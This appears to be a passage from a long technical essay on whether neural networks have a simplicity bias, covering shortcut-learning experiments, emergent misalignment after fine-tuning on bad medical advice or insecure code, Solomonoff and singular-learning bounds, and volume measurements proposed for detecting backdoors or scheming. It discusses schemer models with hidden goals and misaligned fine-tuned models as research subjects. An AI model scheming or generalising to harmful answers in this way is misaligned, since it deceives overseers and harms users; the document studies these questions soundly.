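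The success of the Gaussian process makes this limitation clearer. In its basic form, it describes infinitely wide networks whose hidden units don't learn any features of the data, yet Mingard and colleagues found that it closely matched the functions computed by their small trained networks. Because a model with no learned features can reproduce the statistics of networks that may have them, those statistics can't show whether a network has learned features. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, lists the role of feature learning among the problems that its methods are "unlikely to solve".

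The sampling experiments are also hard to apply to the argument about hidden goals. They require comparing networks on a fixed list of inputs, and nobody can yet write down a list that includes the situations in which a schemer and a sincere model would behave differently.

The Wang-Landau method divides up the weight space by test accuracy, but in principle it would work equally well with any other quantity that a computer can measure on a network, including the result of a test for a particular algorithm. Researchers could then estimate what share of the networks that fit the data solve the task by search and what share use rules of thumb. The test would have to run hundreds of millions of times without human help and be reliable enough that a network couldn't pass by accident. This may be feasible for a toy network, once researchers know which algorithms to look for.

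## Experiments on which of two fitting rules a network learns

Sampling experiments compare whole tables of answers, which is practical only for very small inputs. For larger inputs, researchers can choose two rules and test which one a network follows. They build training data that both rules fit equally well, train the network, and test it on inputs where the rules give different answers. The result shows how a network answers new inputs, the second level of prediction, but not how it computes those answers. It supports simplicity bias only if the researchers could tell which rule was simpler before they saw which one the network followed.

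### Colour against shape

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran an experiment similar to Hubinger's example of coloured shapes. They trained networks to sort pictures of simple figures into three classes. In the training pictures, colour, shape, size and orientation all matched the class, so one class might contain only small red squares at a particular angle. The test pictures mixed these properties freely. A network that sorts by colour alone gets every test picture right if the pictures are labelled by colour, but only a third right if they are labelled by shape, because colour and shape match the same class in a third of the combinations.

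All three architectures classified by colour and scored close to 100% on the colour test. A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer scored about 33% on every other property, while a residual network also learned a little about size, shape and orientation. When the researchers removed colour as an option, the networks favoured size. The ranking stayed the same over ten random starts. In photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of the three fully explained how they classified the training combinations. They probably also used a property that nobody had labelled, which is a risk in any experiment that tests a short list of rules.

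Scimeca and colleagues attribute the ranking to Kolmogorov complexity, and report that their estimates of each property's complexity correlated well with the networks' preferences. They also found that solutions based on the preferred property occupy more of the weight space. But their explanation depends on how well their proxy estimates Kolmogorov complexity.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how well a probe could read colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of untrained networks with random weights. In both architectures they tried, colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They suggest that this ranking might predict which features a network keeps after training. The ranking can be made before the outcome is known, but it measures how well a random network passes on each feature, which isn't the same as how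 short the feature's description is.

### One threshold against many

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) designed artificial tasks with features they could rank by simplicity before training. Each feature is a number. For a linear feature, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. For a banded feature, the classes alternate along the number line, so five bands need four thresholds. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies it as well as possible.

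Researchers trained networks on data with one linear feature and 49 features with five bands, each enough on its own to predict the label perfectly. They tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. After they shuffled the linear feature, the network ranked one class above the other no better than chance, a score of 0.5. Shuffling all the banded features left the score at a perfect 1.0. The result was the same with 249 banded features. Yet when they removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy with the banded ones.

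Four standard image classifiers also relied on the simpler feature, the digit, in pictures that placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. They ignored the photographs, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

The networks preferred the simpler feature even when it was less accurate. In another task, the linear feature was right only 95% of the time, while each of the others, now with seven bands, was always right. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and scored about 95% on new examples. They fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples, so they must have memorised many of the examples that the linear feature got wrong.

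Shah and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the task, a network with one hidden layer learns to rely almost entirely on the linear feature. But all these features are artificial. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that researchers turned to partly synthetic data because they lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Counting thresholds works for a feature that is a number on a line, but not for one like "looks like a truck".

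### When a complex rule pays for itself

The compression theory of Marty and colleagues says when a network should give up a simple but unreliable rule. For N training examples, it predicts that the network will learn the rule with the smallest total

description of the rule in bits + N × average bits per label.

The second term measures the rule's errors. If a rule gives the correct label probability p, recording that label takes −log2 p bits. This is one bit for a coin-toss guess and almost zero for a confident correct answer.

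Suppose a complex rule takes 500 bits more to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.05 bits per example. This is about what a perfect rule saves over a shortcut that is right 994 times in 1,000. The complex rule breaks even at

500 / 0.05 = 10,000 examples.

A less accurate shortcut, right only 75% of the time, would use 0.81 extra bits per example, so the complex rule would give the shorter total description much sooner, after about 620 examples.

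Marty and colleagues used handwritten digits coloured red or green to test which of two rules a network learns. The network had to classify each digit as less than 5 or at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always predicted the right answer, and its colour predicted it 75% of the time.

To predict the switch, they needed to measure each rule's complexity in bits. They shuffled every feature except one, so that only one rule could work, and trained networks on larger and larger samples. At each stage they recorded how many more bits it took to encode labels the network hadn't yet seen using its predictions than using those of a fully trained network. The sum of this excess over all the labels is the rule's complexity. If the excess is half a bit for each of the first 1,000 labels and zero after that, the rule's complexity is 500 bits.

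They then trained new networks on the data with all the features in place, and shuffled colour or shape in the test images to see which reduced performance more. Across many versions of the task, the sample sizes at which the networks switched correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. When the researchers made colour less reliable, the networks switched away from it earlier, as the theory predicts. The change was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden one because it covers only rules that use a single kind of feature.

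More data can also make a network switch away from the rule people want. In another version, the digit's shape indicated the wrong label 15% of the time. Colour was useless by itself, but a pattern at the edge of the image showed which of two colour codes applied, so a network that memorised all 100 patterns could be right every time. Networks relied on the digit's shape with moderate amounts of data but switched to the patterns with more, learning a rule that would fail on any image with an unfamiliar pattern.

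This account may also explain why Shah's networks kept the unreliable linear feature. That feature gave no information about 10% of the examples, so a banded feature would save about 0.1 bits per example. If a network needs 20,000 examples to learn the bands and guesses until then, learning them takes about 20,000 bits, and the savings won't offset that until about 200,000 examples. A training set can therefore be large enough for a network to learn a rule on its own but too small for the network to choose that rule over another.

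Marty and colleagues measured how quickly the same sort of network learns each rule on its own. They did this in separate training runs rather than inferring it from which rule won, so their result is a real prediction, but a limited one. It shows that learning speed and accuracy together predict the winner, not that the rule with the shortest program wins. Someone also has to name the candidate rules and prepare data in which only one of them works. That is easy with coloured digits, but nobody knows how to do it for the possible goals of an AI system.

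### Noisy parity in two architectures

Marty and colleagues used only small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared MLPs with transformers. The features in this study are parities. Half the positions in a string of bits count, and the label indicates whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd. The network has to learn which positions count, and there are 70 possible sets of positions with 8 bits, 12,870 with 16, and 705,432 with 22. Paren could therefore set a feature's difficulty in advance by choosing the length of the string, and its reliability by making it wrong for a chosen fraction of examples.

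Both architectures learned a 16-bit parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the possible strings, although memorising those examples would have fitted the training data equally well. When the training set grew to 80,000 examples but training stayed at 10,000 steps, the MLP now learned parities of up to 22 bits. The transformer could no longer fit an 18-bit parity even on its training examples, scoring 50.6%, but it learned the same parity perfectly with ten times as many steps. Its failure came mostly from too little training, though larger and more varied training sets still slowed its learning when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion.

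Noise had the opposite effect. Transformers often recovered the parity from unreliable labels, while MLPs tended to memorise the wrong ones. Paren concludes that transformers have the stronger simplicity bias, which helps them ignore noise but makes long parities harder to learn. The comparison can't establish that architecture is the cause, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and a lower learning rate. Only the transformers used weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both techniques discourage memorisation, so they alone might explain the resistance to noise. Paren says the study isn't meant as a head-to-head evaluation.

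When two parities competed, the architectures behaved much more alike. One parity had 8 bits and was right 85% of the time, and the other varied in length and reliability. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use whichever was more reliable, as we would expect from the compression account. A harder task combined five short parities that were right 60% of the time with one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, neither architecture learned to use the reliable parity if it had 10 bits or more, unless the short parities had only two bits, in which case both could learn to use a reliable parity of up to 12 bits.

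These results also show that a short program can be hard to learn. A program for a 22-bit parity needs a line of code and 22 more bits to specify which positions count, while a list of 8,000 memorised labels needs about 8,000 bits. Any learner that chose the shortest program would therefore choose the parity. But a transformer that Paren trained on 8,000 examples of a 22-bit parity scored 82.2% on the training examples and 50.6% on new ones, so it had memorised much of the data and performed at chance on the rest. The reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised about learned search can therefore arise even for a very short program.

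### Narrow and general misbehaviour in language models

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a smaller set of examples, after it has already learned a great deal. Marty and colleagues suggest that the earlier training does part of the learning that a rule requires. The easiest rule to learn would then depend on which concepts the model already has.

The most studied example is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. A model could have fit the same data by writing insecure code and otherwise behaving normally. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. Explanations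 for the result came only after it was discovered.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues tried to explain emergent misalignment in a 2025 research update, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. When bad advice made up a sixth of the mixture, the model still became generally misaligned. When they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

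Researchers trained a model to give bad advice only on medicine by adding a penalty for any change in its answers on non-medical subjects. The model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no harmful answers to the general test questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it.

The researchers compared the two solutions in three forms: a list of numbers added to the model's activations, a small set of extra weights, and a larger set of extra weights.

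- **Weight norm.** They scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the medical training data at every size. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to do its best, and even then its loss was higher than the general solution's.
- **Noise.** They replaced each set of weights x with √(1 − ε²) x + ε y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.1 this keeps 99.5% of the original and mixes in a tenth as much noise. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more.
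- **Further training.** They removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training on the medical data. It became generally misaligned.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues again found the general solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability.

The general solution is simpler by weight norm, but it changed the model's answers about twice as much as the narrow solution did, even on medical questions, so it isn't simpler by that measure. The two solutions also don't fit the data equally well. If the general one has a lower loss, training could favour it for that reason, without any simplicity bias.

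One of the researchers suggested why a general model might perform better than a narrow one. A narrow model has to recognise that a question is medical, and its loss is high whenever it fails. If it gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.9 in 98% of cases, but only 0.001 in the 2% where it fails to recognise the subject, its average loss is 0.35 bits. A model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.85 has an average loss of only 0.23 bits. A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The researcher hadn't yet tested the idea.

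The comparison is also uneven, because the general solution came from training on the medical data alone, while the narrow one came from training with an extra penalty. We would therefore expect the narrow one to fit the medical data less well and to change when the penalty is removed. The direction of the change is more informative, because the model moved towards general misalignment and not towards a better narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules on a model trained to give risky financial advice, and found no run that fitted the data equally well with notably less general misalignment. Since they varied only the schedule, every run may have reached the same kind of solution.

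Resistance to noise may matter less than norm. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) trained networks on small arithmetic tasks with a method that favours weights that can shift with almost no rise in loss. By itself, this method produced very stable networks that had only memorised their examples. The networks generalised when the researchers added weight decay, which reduces the norm.

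Turner, Soligo and colleagues chose these measures after they knew that ordinary fine-tuning produces the general solution. The comparison still tests the explanation, because norm and stability could have favoured the narrow solution. But it isn't a forecast, because the general solution they measured came from ordinary fine-tuning. A forecast would need an estimate of how complex each solution is before that training run, like the one Marty and colleagues made for colour and shape.

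The effect also varies more than a simple preference for general rules would suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Models mastered the narrow task first and became misaligned later, so stopping early usually prevented the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. If behaving badly in general were the simplest way to learn the task, we would expect misalignment and task mastery to appear together. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length largely explained why good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model so quickly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested.

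Li and colleagues made a prediction before fine-tuning, but based it on similarity instead of simplicity. They ran the original model on the fine-tuning prompts and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt's internal activations lay from the average of the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because it comes from the best layer in each model and from scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts. In three of the four data sets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more ways to answer badly.

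They also found that the form of the data matters. When they rewrote bad advice as code with the same content, the general misalignment it caused dropped by an average of 52.5%. This is hard to explain if the only choice is between one narrow rule and one general rule. For each fine-tuned model, they extracted the direction in its activations associated with harmful answers. In one model family, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned, so models that all look generally misaligned may have learned different things inside.

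## Mathematical theories that turn simplicity into bounds

A mathematical theory could in principle cover every rule a network might learn, whereas experiments with two competing rules can only compare rules that somebody has thought of. The theories in this area give an upper bound on a learner's total error that depends on how complex a good rule is. They describe an idealised learner that starts with a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, so they apply to real training only to the extent that gradient descent behaves like that learner.

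### Predicting with every program at once

Ray Solomonoff proposed the oldest of these theories in 1964. A predictor using Solomonoff induction treats every program in some programming language as a possible source of the data. Each program starts with a weight of about 2^−length, so a program 10 bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Whenever new data arrive, the predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to those data. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

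The error bound takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose that one program starts with weight w. The average gives any sequence of data at least w times the probability that this program gives it, because the other programs can only add to the total. If we measure the loss on each outcome as −log2 of the probability given to it, then

predictor's total loss ≤ program's total loss + log2(1/w).

For a 100-bit program, w is 2^−100 and the last term is 100 bits, so the predictor loses at most 100 bits more than that program, however long the data sequence is. If the program gives every true outcome probability 1, the predictor can give a probability below one half to fewer than 100 of the true outcomes, since each one adds more than a bit to its loss.

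This proof works for any starting weights that add up to no more than 1, so it doesn't depend on simplicity. The weights could even favour long programs, though the penalty would then be small for those programs and large for short ones. Tom Sterkenburg makes this point in *Solomonoff induction*, where he argues that the predictor is reliable because every program has some weight, and that it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds.

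No computer can run the full method. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable predictor eventually learns every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing an outcome to which it gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor loses at least one bit on every item. Every learner we can run therefore fails on some perfectly regular data.

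In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) makes the method computable by limiting the length, memory and running time of the programs. The bound then compares the predictor with any program within those limits, even if that program only approximates the true source of the data. Switching to another universal machine (one that can run any program) adds a fixed number of bits to the bound, as long as the new machine has somewhat more time and memory.

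### A bound for neural networks

Bushnaq then replaces programs with settings of a network's weights. Each weight starts out equally likely to lie anywhere in a fixed range. Choose any setting w* that predicts the labels well, and a tolerance ε. Let S be the share of the whole weight space taken up by settings that agree with w*, meaning that on every possible input their log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε bits. After N labelled examples,

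learner's total loss ≤ total loss of w* + N × ε + log2(1/S).

The proof follows the same steps as before. The learner averages over all weight settings, and we discard every setting that disagrees with w*. Each remaining setting gives each label at least 2^−ε times the probability w* gives it. So the learner gives the whole set of labels at least S × 2^(−Nε) times the probability w* gives it. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

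Suppose S is 2^−1,000 and ε is 0.001. After 100,000 examples, the excess loss is at most 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 bits, or 0.011 bits per example. After 1,000 examples, it is at most 1,001 bits, or about one bit per example, and a learner could meet that bound on yes-or-no labels by giving each label a probability of one half. The bound is useful only when the examples greatly outnumber the bits needed to pick out w*.

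Unlike most learning theory, Bushnaq's bound doesn't require new inputs to come from the same source as the training data, because S counts only settings that agree with w* on all inputs. For example, the bound still holds if a learner that has seen only outdoor photographs of animals starts to receive indoor ones.

This guarantee has two limitations. The learner in the theorem keeps receiving correct labels after the change and updating on them, whereas developers usually freeze a network's weights before deploying it. The bound also limits only the total loss, not when the losses occur. If the outdoor photographs used up 200 of the 1,000 bits, the other 800 would allow about 80 indoor photographs on which the learner gives the correct label a probability of one in a thousand. The bound is a prediction about average error, the coarsest of the four levels, so a few disastrous answers on rare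 inputs would be consistent with it.

### Do random weights behave like random programs?

The bound holds whichever functions have a large S. Bushnaq offers two conjectures to connect it with short programs. One is that a universal computer with limited time and memory can learn anything a network learns easily, with an overhead equal to the length of a description of the network's architecture. He thinks something like this is true because a computer can simulate a network.

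The other conjecture, which goes in the opposite direction, is that a network can learn whatever a short program computes, using a number of bits equal to the program's length plus a fixed number for setting up a universal computer inside the network. The compression argument for learned search would gain the most support from this conjecture, since a short search program would then be guaranteed to occupy a substantial share of the weight space.

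Bushnaq thinks this second conjecture is false for networks in general. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable numbers, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs. The conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a computer, such as recurrent networks and transformers that write out a chain of thought. He originally expected that ability to be enough, but couldn't complete the proof for transformers.

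Bushnaq explains the difficulty in the comments on *From SLT to AIT*. Part of the transformer simulates a computer, and the rest stores the program, with one ReLU unit for each bit. A short program leaves many units unused. The counting works only if the weights of those units can take any value, like the leftover bits after a short program. But an unused unit has to stay switched off, and a strongly negative bias (a constant added to the unit's input) will do that only if the unit's other weights aren't large enough to overcome it. The weights are therefore fairly but not completely free, and Bushnaq keeps getting a bound that multiplies the program's length by a factor greater than 1. When a commenter asked whether the proof worked for recurrent networks, he replied that he hadn't tried it.

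The guarantee weakens quickly as the factor grows. Ignoring the overhead of the simulated computer, a factor of 1 would guarantee a 300-bit program a share of at least 2^−300, while a factor of 5 would guarantee only 2^−1,500. These are also only minimum shares, and other solutions, such as collections of rules of thumb, might have much larger shares.

In *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch of the same project, Bushnaq expects the volume in a plain feedforward network to reflect something more like circuit size, so even the conjecture would not be about program length for networks without loops. Each repetition of a search's loop would then add to its complexity, as critics of the compression argument had objected. Bushnaq also mentions that a Bayesian learner can solve parity but SGD can't, so training may not find a solution, even one that takes up a large share of the possible weight settings.

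### Volume and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, asks how quickly the volume around a solution shrinks as we demand a better fit. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher than the solution's. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ,

where λ is the learning coefficient.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss stays below ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the valley has a flatter bottom and λ is 1/4. Making the tolerance ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the volume to a hundredth in the w² valley but only to a tenth in the w⁴ valley. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. If a model has d weights and the loss rises like w² in every direction, λ is d/2, the highest value possible at such a minimum. Each time we halve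 the tolerance, we need about λ more bits to specify the weights precisely enough.

Neural networks are "singular" because their solutions have directions in which the loss is flatter than quadratic. In a ReLU network, for example, we can double the weights going into a unit and halve those going out without changing the function. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, is interested in how regions of weight space can differ in their symmetries, reflecting qualitatively different ways of modelling the data. He says that symmetries like the ReLU one would be a boring technicality on their own.

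The learning coefficient affects which region a Bayesian learner prefers. After n examples, weights with a loss ε higher per example are less probable by a factor of e^(−nε), so only weights within about 1/n of the best loss still matter. Their volume is about (1/n)^λ. If the solution's average loss is L, it gives the data a probability of e^(−nL). Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

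F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The learner puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest F. L is in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose that a complex solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one, but a learning coefficient 10 higher. The complex solution becomes more probable when

0.001 × n > 10 × log n,

which happens at about 117,000 examples. The change is abrupt. At 100,000 examples the simple solution is more than three million times as probable as the complex one, and at 130,000 the complex solution is about 200,000 times as probable as the simple one. The rule that Marty and colleagues used to predict when a network abandons a shortcut has the same form, except that their cost of complexity is fixed and this one grows slowly with the data.

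The formula leaves out the constant in front of ε^λ. If the complex region also had a fixed disadvantage of 20 nats, the switch would come at about 138,000 examples instead of 117,000. The constant becomes negligible with unlimited data, but it may still matter for a large network with a finite training set. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues against relying too heavily on the unlimited-data limit and recommends describing networks by quantities from physics, such as free energy and heat capacity.

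A low learning coefficient also doesn't have to mean a short program. A commenter on *Proof idea* argued that program length enters Solomonoff's bound only through the choice of prior. When weights can vary continuously, the prior contributes a fixed amount while λ log n keeps growing, so program length matters much only if λ depends on it. Bushnaq replied that λ does depend on it in an architecture that can store and run programs, because each bit of code the network doesn't need leaves some weights free. They ended up roughly agreeing that a short program guarantees a fairly low λ but not the reverse, because a network may have more efficient ways to compute the same thing than running a program on a simulated computer. Bushnaq said he was least confident about the exact relation between program length and λ.

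### Measuring the volume around a trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) directly measured the volume of the region around a trained network where its predictions stay nearly the same. They moved away from the network in a random direction in weight space until its predictions had changed by an average of 0.01 nats. They repeated this in many directions and combined the distances to estimate the probability that randomly drawn initial weights would land in the region.

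Estimating the region's volume is hard because it has so many dimensions. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further than in another contributes about 10^134,000 times as much volume. The few longest directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose sampled flatter directions more often, using information about the slopes that the Adam training method already records, and corrected for this in the average. The method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so when two versions of it disagree, they trust the larger estimate.

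For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store a weight. The estimated probability may be much too small, or the distribution of initial weights may be an inefficient code for trained ones. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth. If the figure were right, a bound like Bushnaq's would need about 12 billion words or word fragments for the 1.2 billion bits to average a tenth of a bit each. Bushnaq's own bound would need even more, because it requires agreement on every input, not just on average.

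Comparisons of volume between networks may be more reliable than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in the usual way, and another of the same design with an extra penalty that pushed it to do badly on a set of held-out images. This "poisoned" classifier still fitted its training data but generalised worse, and it had a smaller volume. They could detect the difference in volume using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved the same. They hope such measurements will eventually help detect backdoors or scheming.

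For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. Volume tends to shrink as any network learns, so a large volume can mean that a network hasn't learned much yet. Anyone using volume to look for hidden behaviour would need to compare the network with a known clean one that had learned the task equally well.

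The measurements don't show the degeneracy that singular learning theory is about. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance for Pythia, the volume changed at about the rate expected if the change in predictions grew quadratically with distance from the trained weights in every direction, which corresponds to a learning coefficient of λ = d/2. Earlier estimates for trained networks had always been lower. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference arises because they measured changes in predictions instead of loss, or because their bell-shaped prior limits how much volume the flat directions can add.

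### Learning as a search for programs

Some researchers propose that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given data. They use "program" to mean a computation built from small parts that each handle only a few inputs, like the gates of a circuit. On this view, gradient descent finds compact programs, although it adjusts continuous weights and never lists candidate programs. Solomonoff induction would then be the ideal that training roughly approximates.

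One argument for this view comes from the number of weights a network would need if its tasks had no structure. To approximate every smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε, standard methods need at least about ε^(−d/r) adjustable numbers, where r measures how smooth the functions are. With 100 inputs, r = 2 and an error of 0.1, that is about 10^50 numbers. Photographs have far more than 100 pixels, yet networks classify them with a few million weights, so the functions they learn must be very unusual. Functions that small circuits can compute are unusual in this way, because a network of moderate size can represent any of them.

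This is good evidence that real tasks have compact solutions of some kind. It doesn't show that gradient descent prefers the most compact one, or that the solution involves search. The hypothesis also needs a definition of what counts as a program inside a network. Its supporters point out that failing to find one proves little, since neuroscientists' methods would also fail to reveal an old games console's software if they were used to probe its transistors. That is a fair warning about current tools, but it makes the hypothesis difficult to refute. The best support comes from small networks where researchers have identified the whole algorithm.

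### Which functions get the volume

*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents the theory as a way to understand and predict how AI systems generalise, by relating their data to the structures inside them. Joar Skalse, who helped prove that perceptrons favour low-entropy functions, doubts that it can do this. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse objects that the theory doesn't tell us which functions have large volumes, and so leaves out what we most need to know about a network's inductive bias.

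A straight-line model illustrates the objection. Its slope is a³, where the weight a is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The slope is within 0.001 of zero for 10% of that range (a between −0.1 and 0.1), but within 0.001 of 0.5 for only about 0.05% of it. The model is therefore strongly biased toward flat lines, which we might call a simplicity bias. For a flat line, this weight contributes only 1/6 to λ instead of the usual 1/2.

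If the slope is instead a³ + 0.5, the model strongly favours a slope of 0.5, and flat lines get the 0.05%. The free energy formula is correct for both models. It implies that a Bayesian learner will favour functions with a low λ, but we have to examine the model to find out which ones. The same is true of a real network, though the calculation is far harder.

One defender of the theory replied that Bayesian neural networks do obey the free energy formula, which statisticians often regard as a form of Occam's razor. But he accepted that some popular accounts could lead readers to think the theory already explains more about generalisation than it does. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought there was a gap between what people wanted from the theory and what it currently provides. He suggested that Skalse should have set out this gap at the start, perhaps in a table.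 He also argued that Skalse's preferred approach was itself a study of singular models and could count as part of the theory.

These replies defend the mathematics and the research programme, but they do not refute Skalse's main point. Predicting what a network will learn requires results about particular architectures, such as the perceptron proof, or measurements such as those from randomly sampled networks. Singular learning theory can then help show how a preference found this way changes with the amount of data.

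Sterkenburg raises a similar problem for comparisons between neural networks and Solomonoff induction. Any prediction method that a computer can run counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine, because one can design a machine that runs only that method within the given limits. Calling deep learning an approximation is therefore uninformative until somebody specifies the machine.

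Sterkenburg applies this to the work of Mingard and colleagues, who found that random networks favour functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. He thinks the match between this preference and real data is interesting and may be important. But he sees it as a fact about one kind of compression, and as a starting point for asking which data that kind suits.

### How many bits the theory can resolve

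Even an agreed measure of simplicity may be too imprecise to decide between two candidates. Suppose one function takes 300 bits to describe in Python and another takes 310. If random weights behaved like random Python programs, the 300-bit function would be about 1,000 times as likely. But a network's "language" is its architecture, and nobody knows exactly how to translate between that and Python. If translation can change the length of any description by up to 100 bits, the second function might take only 210 bits in the network's language while the first still took 300. The second would then be 90 bits shorter and about 10^27 times as likely. If the first also became 100 bits longer, the difference would grow to 190 bits.

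With a constant of 100 bits, we can be sure of the order only if the original difference is more than 200 bits. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, so 100 isn't pessimistic. Carlsmith's estimate that a schemer's goal might be 50 bits simpler and Hubinger's example of a 10-bit advantage are both well within this margin. A constant of this size couldn't reverse the order if the difference were 10,000 bits, but neither Carlsmith nor Hubinger knows whether it is that large.

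The same constant has little effect on the error bounds, since an extra 100 bits spread over a million examples is 0.0001 bits per example. Data can also correct a bad starting preference, because a function whose loss is 0.01 bits higher per example falls 100 bits behind after 10,000 examples. But if two functions give the same answers throughout training, the data never correct the preference between them. So Solomonoff's theory can predict average error well even when it can't show whether a schemer or a sincere model is more likely.

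Bushnaq's S also ignores mechanisms, as the prior over functions does, so more precise constants wouldn't be enough to predict an algorithm. Suppose settings that use search take up a share of 2^−1,000, and settings that give the same answers with a large table of rules take up 2^−990. The table is then about 1,000 times as likely as search. Swapping the two shares would make search about 1,000 times as likely as the table, but wouldn't change S or the bound.

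Local measurements avoid part of this problem. Scherlis and Belrose count only the weight settings that they can reach in a straight line from a trained network without changing its behaviour too much. If search and the table lie in separate regions, each has its own local volume, and the learning coefficient can also differ between them. But an experimenter would first need a network that searches, another that uses the table, and a reliable way to tell them apart. She would also have to count the regions that contain each mechanism. A single layer of 40 different hidden units can be rearranged in about 10^48 ways without changing what the network does, and each arrangement is a separate point in weight space.

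## The algorithms found in small networks trained on modular arithmetic

To test a prediction about a network's algorithm, researchers need to know which algorithm the network runs. They have come closest to knowing this with small networks that learn addition modulo a prime. To add two numbers modulo 113, we add them as usual and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. This procedure is a very short program, so someone who expected training to find the shortest program would have predicted that the network would add and then subtract.

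The networks that researchers have analyzed mostly use sines and cosines instead. One likely reason is that each number from 0 to 112 enters the network as a separate symbol rather than as a quantity, so an untrained network has no information that 20 is closer to 21 than to 90.

### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising, in 2022, in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained the network with weight decay on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes.

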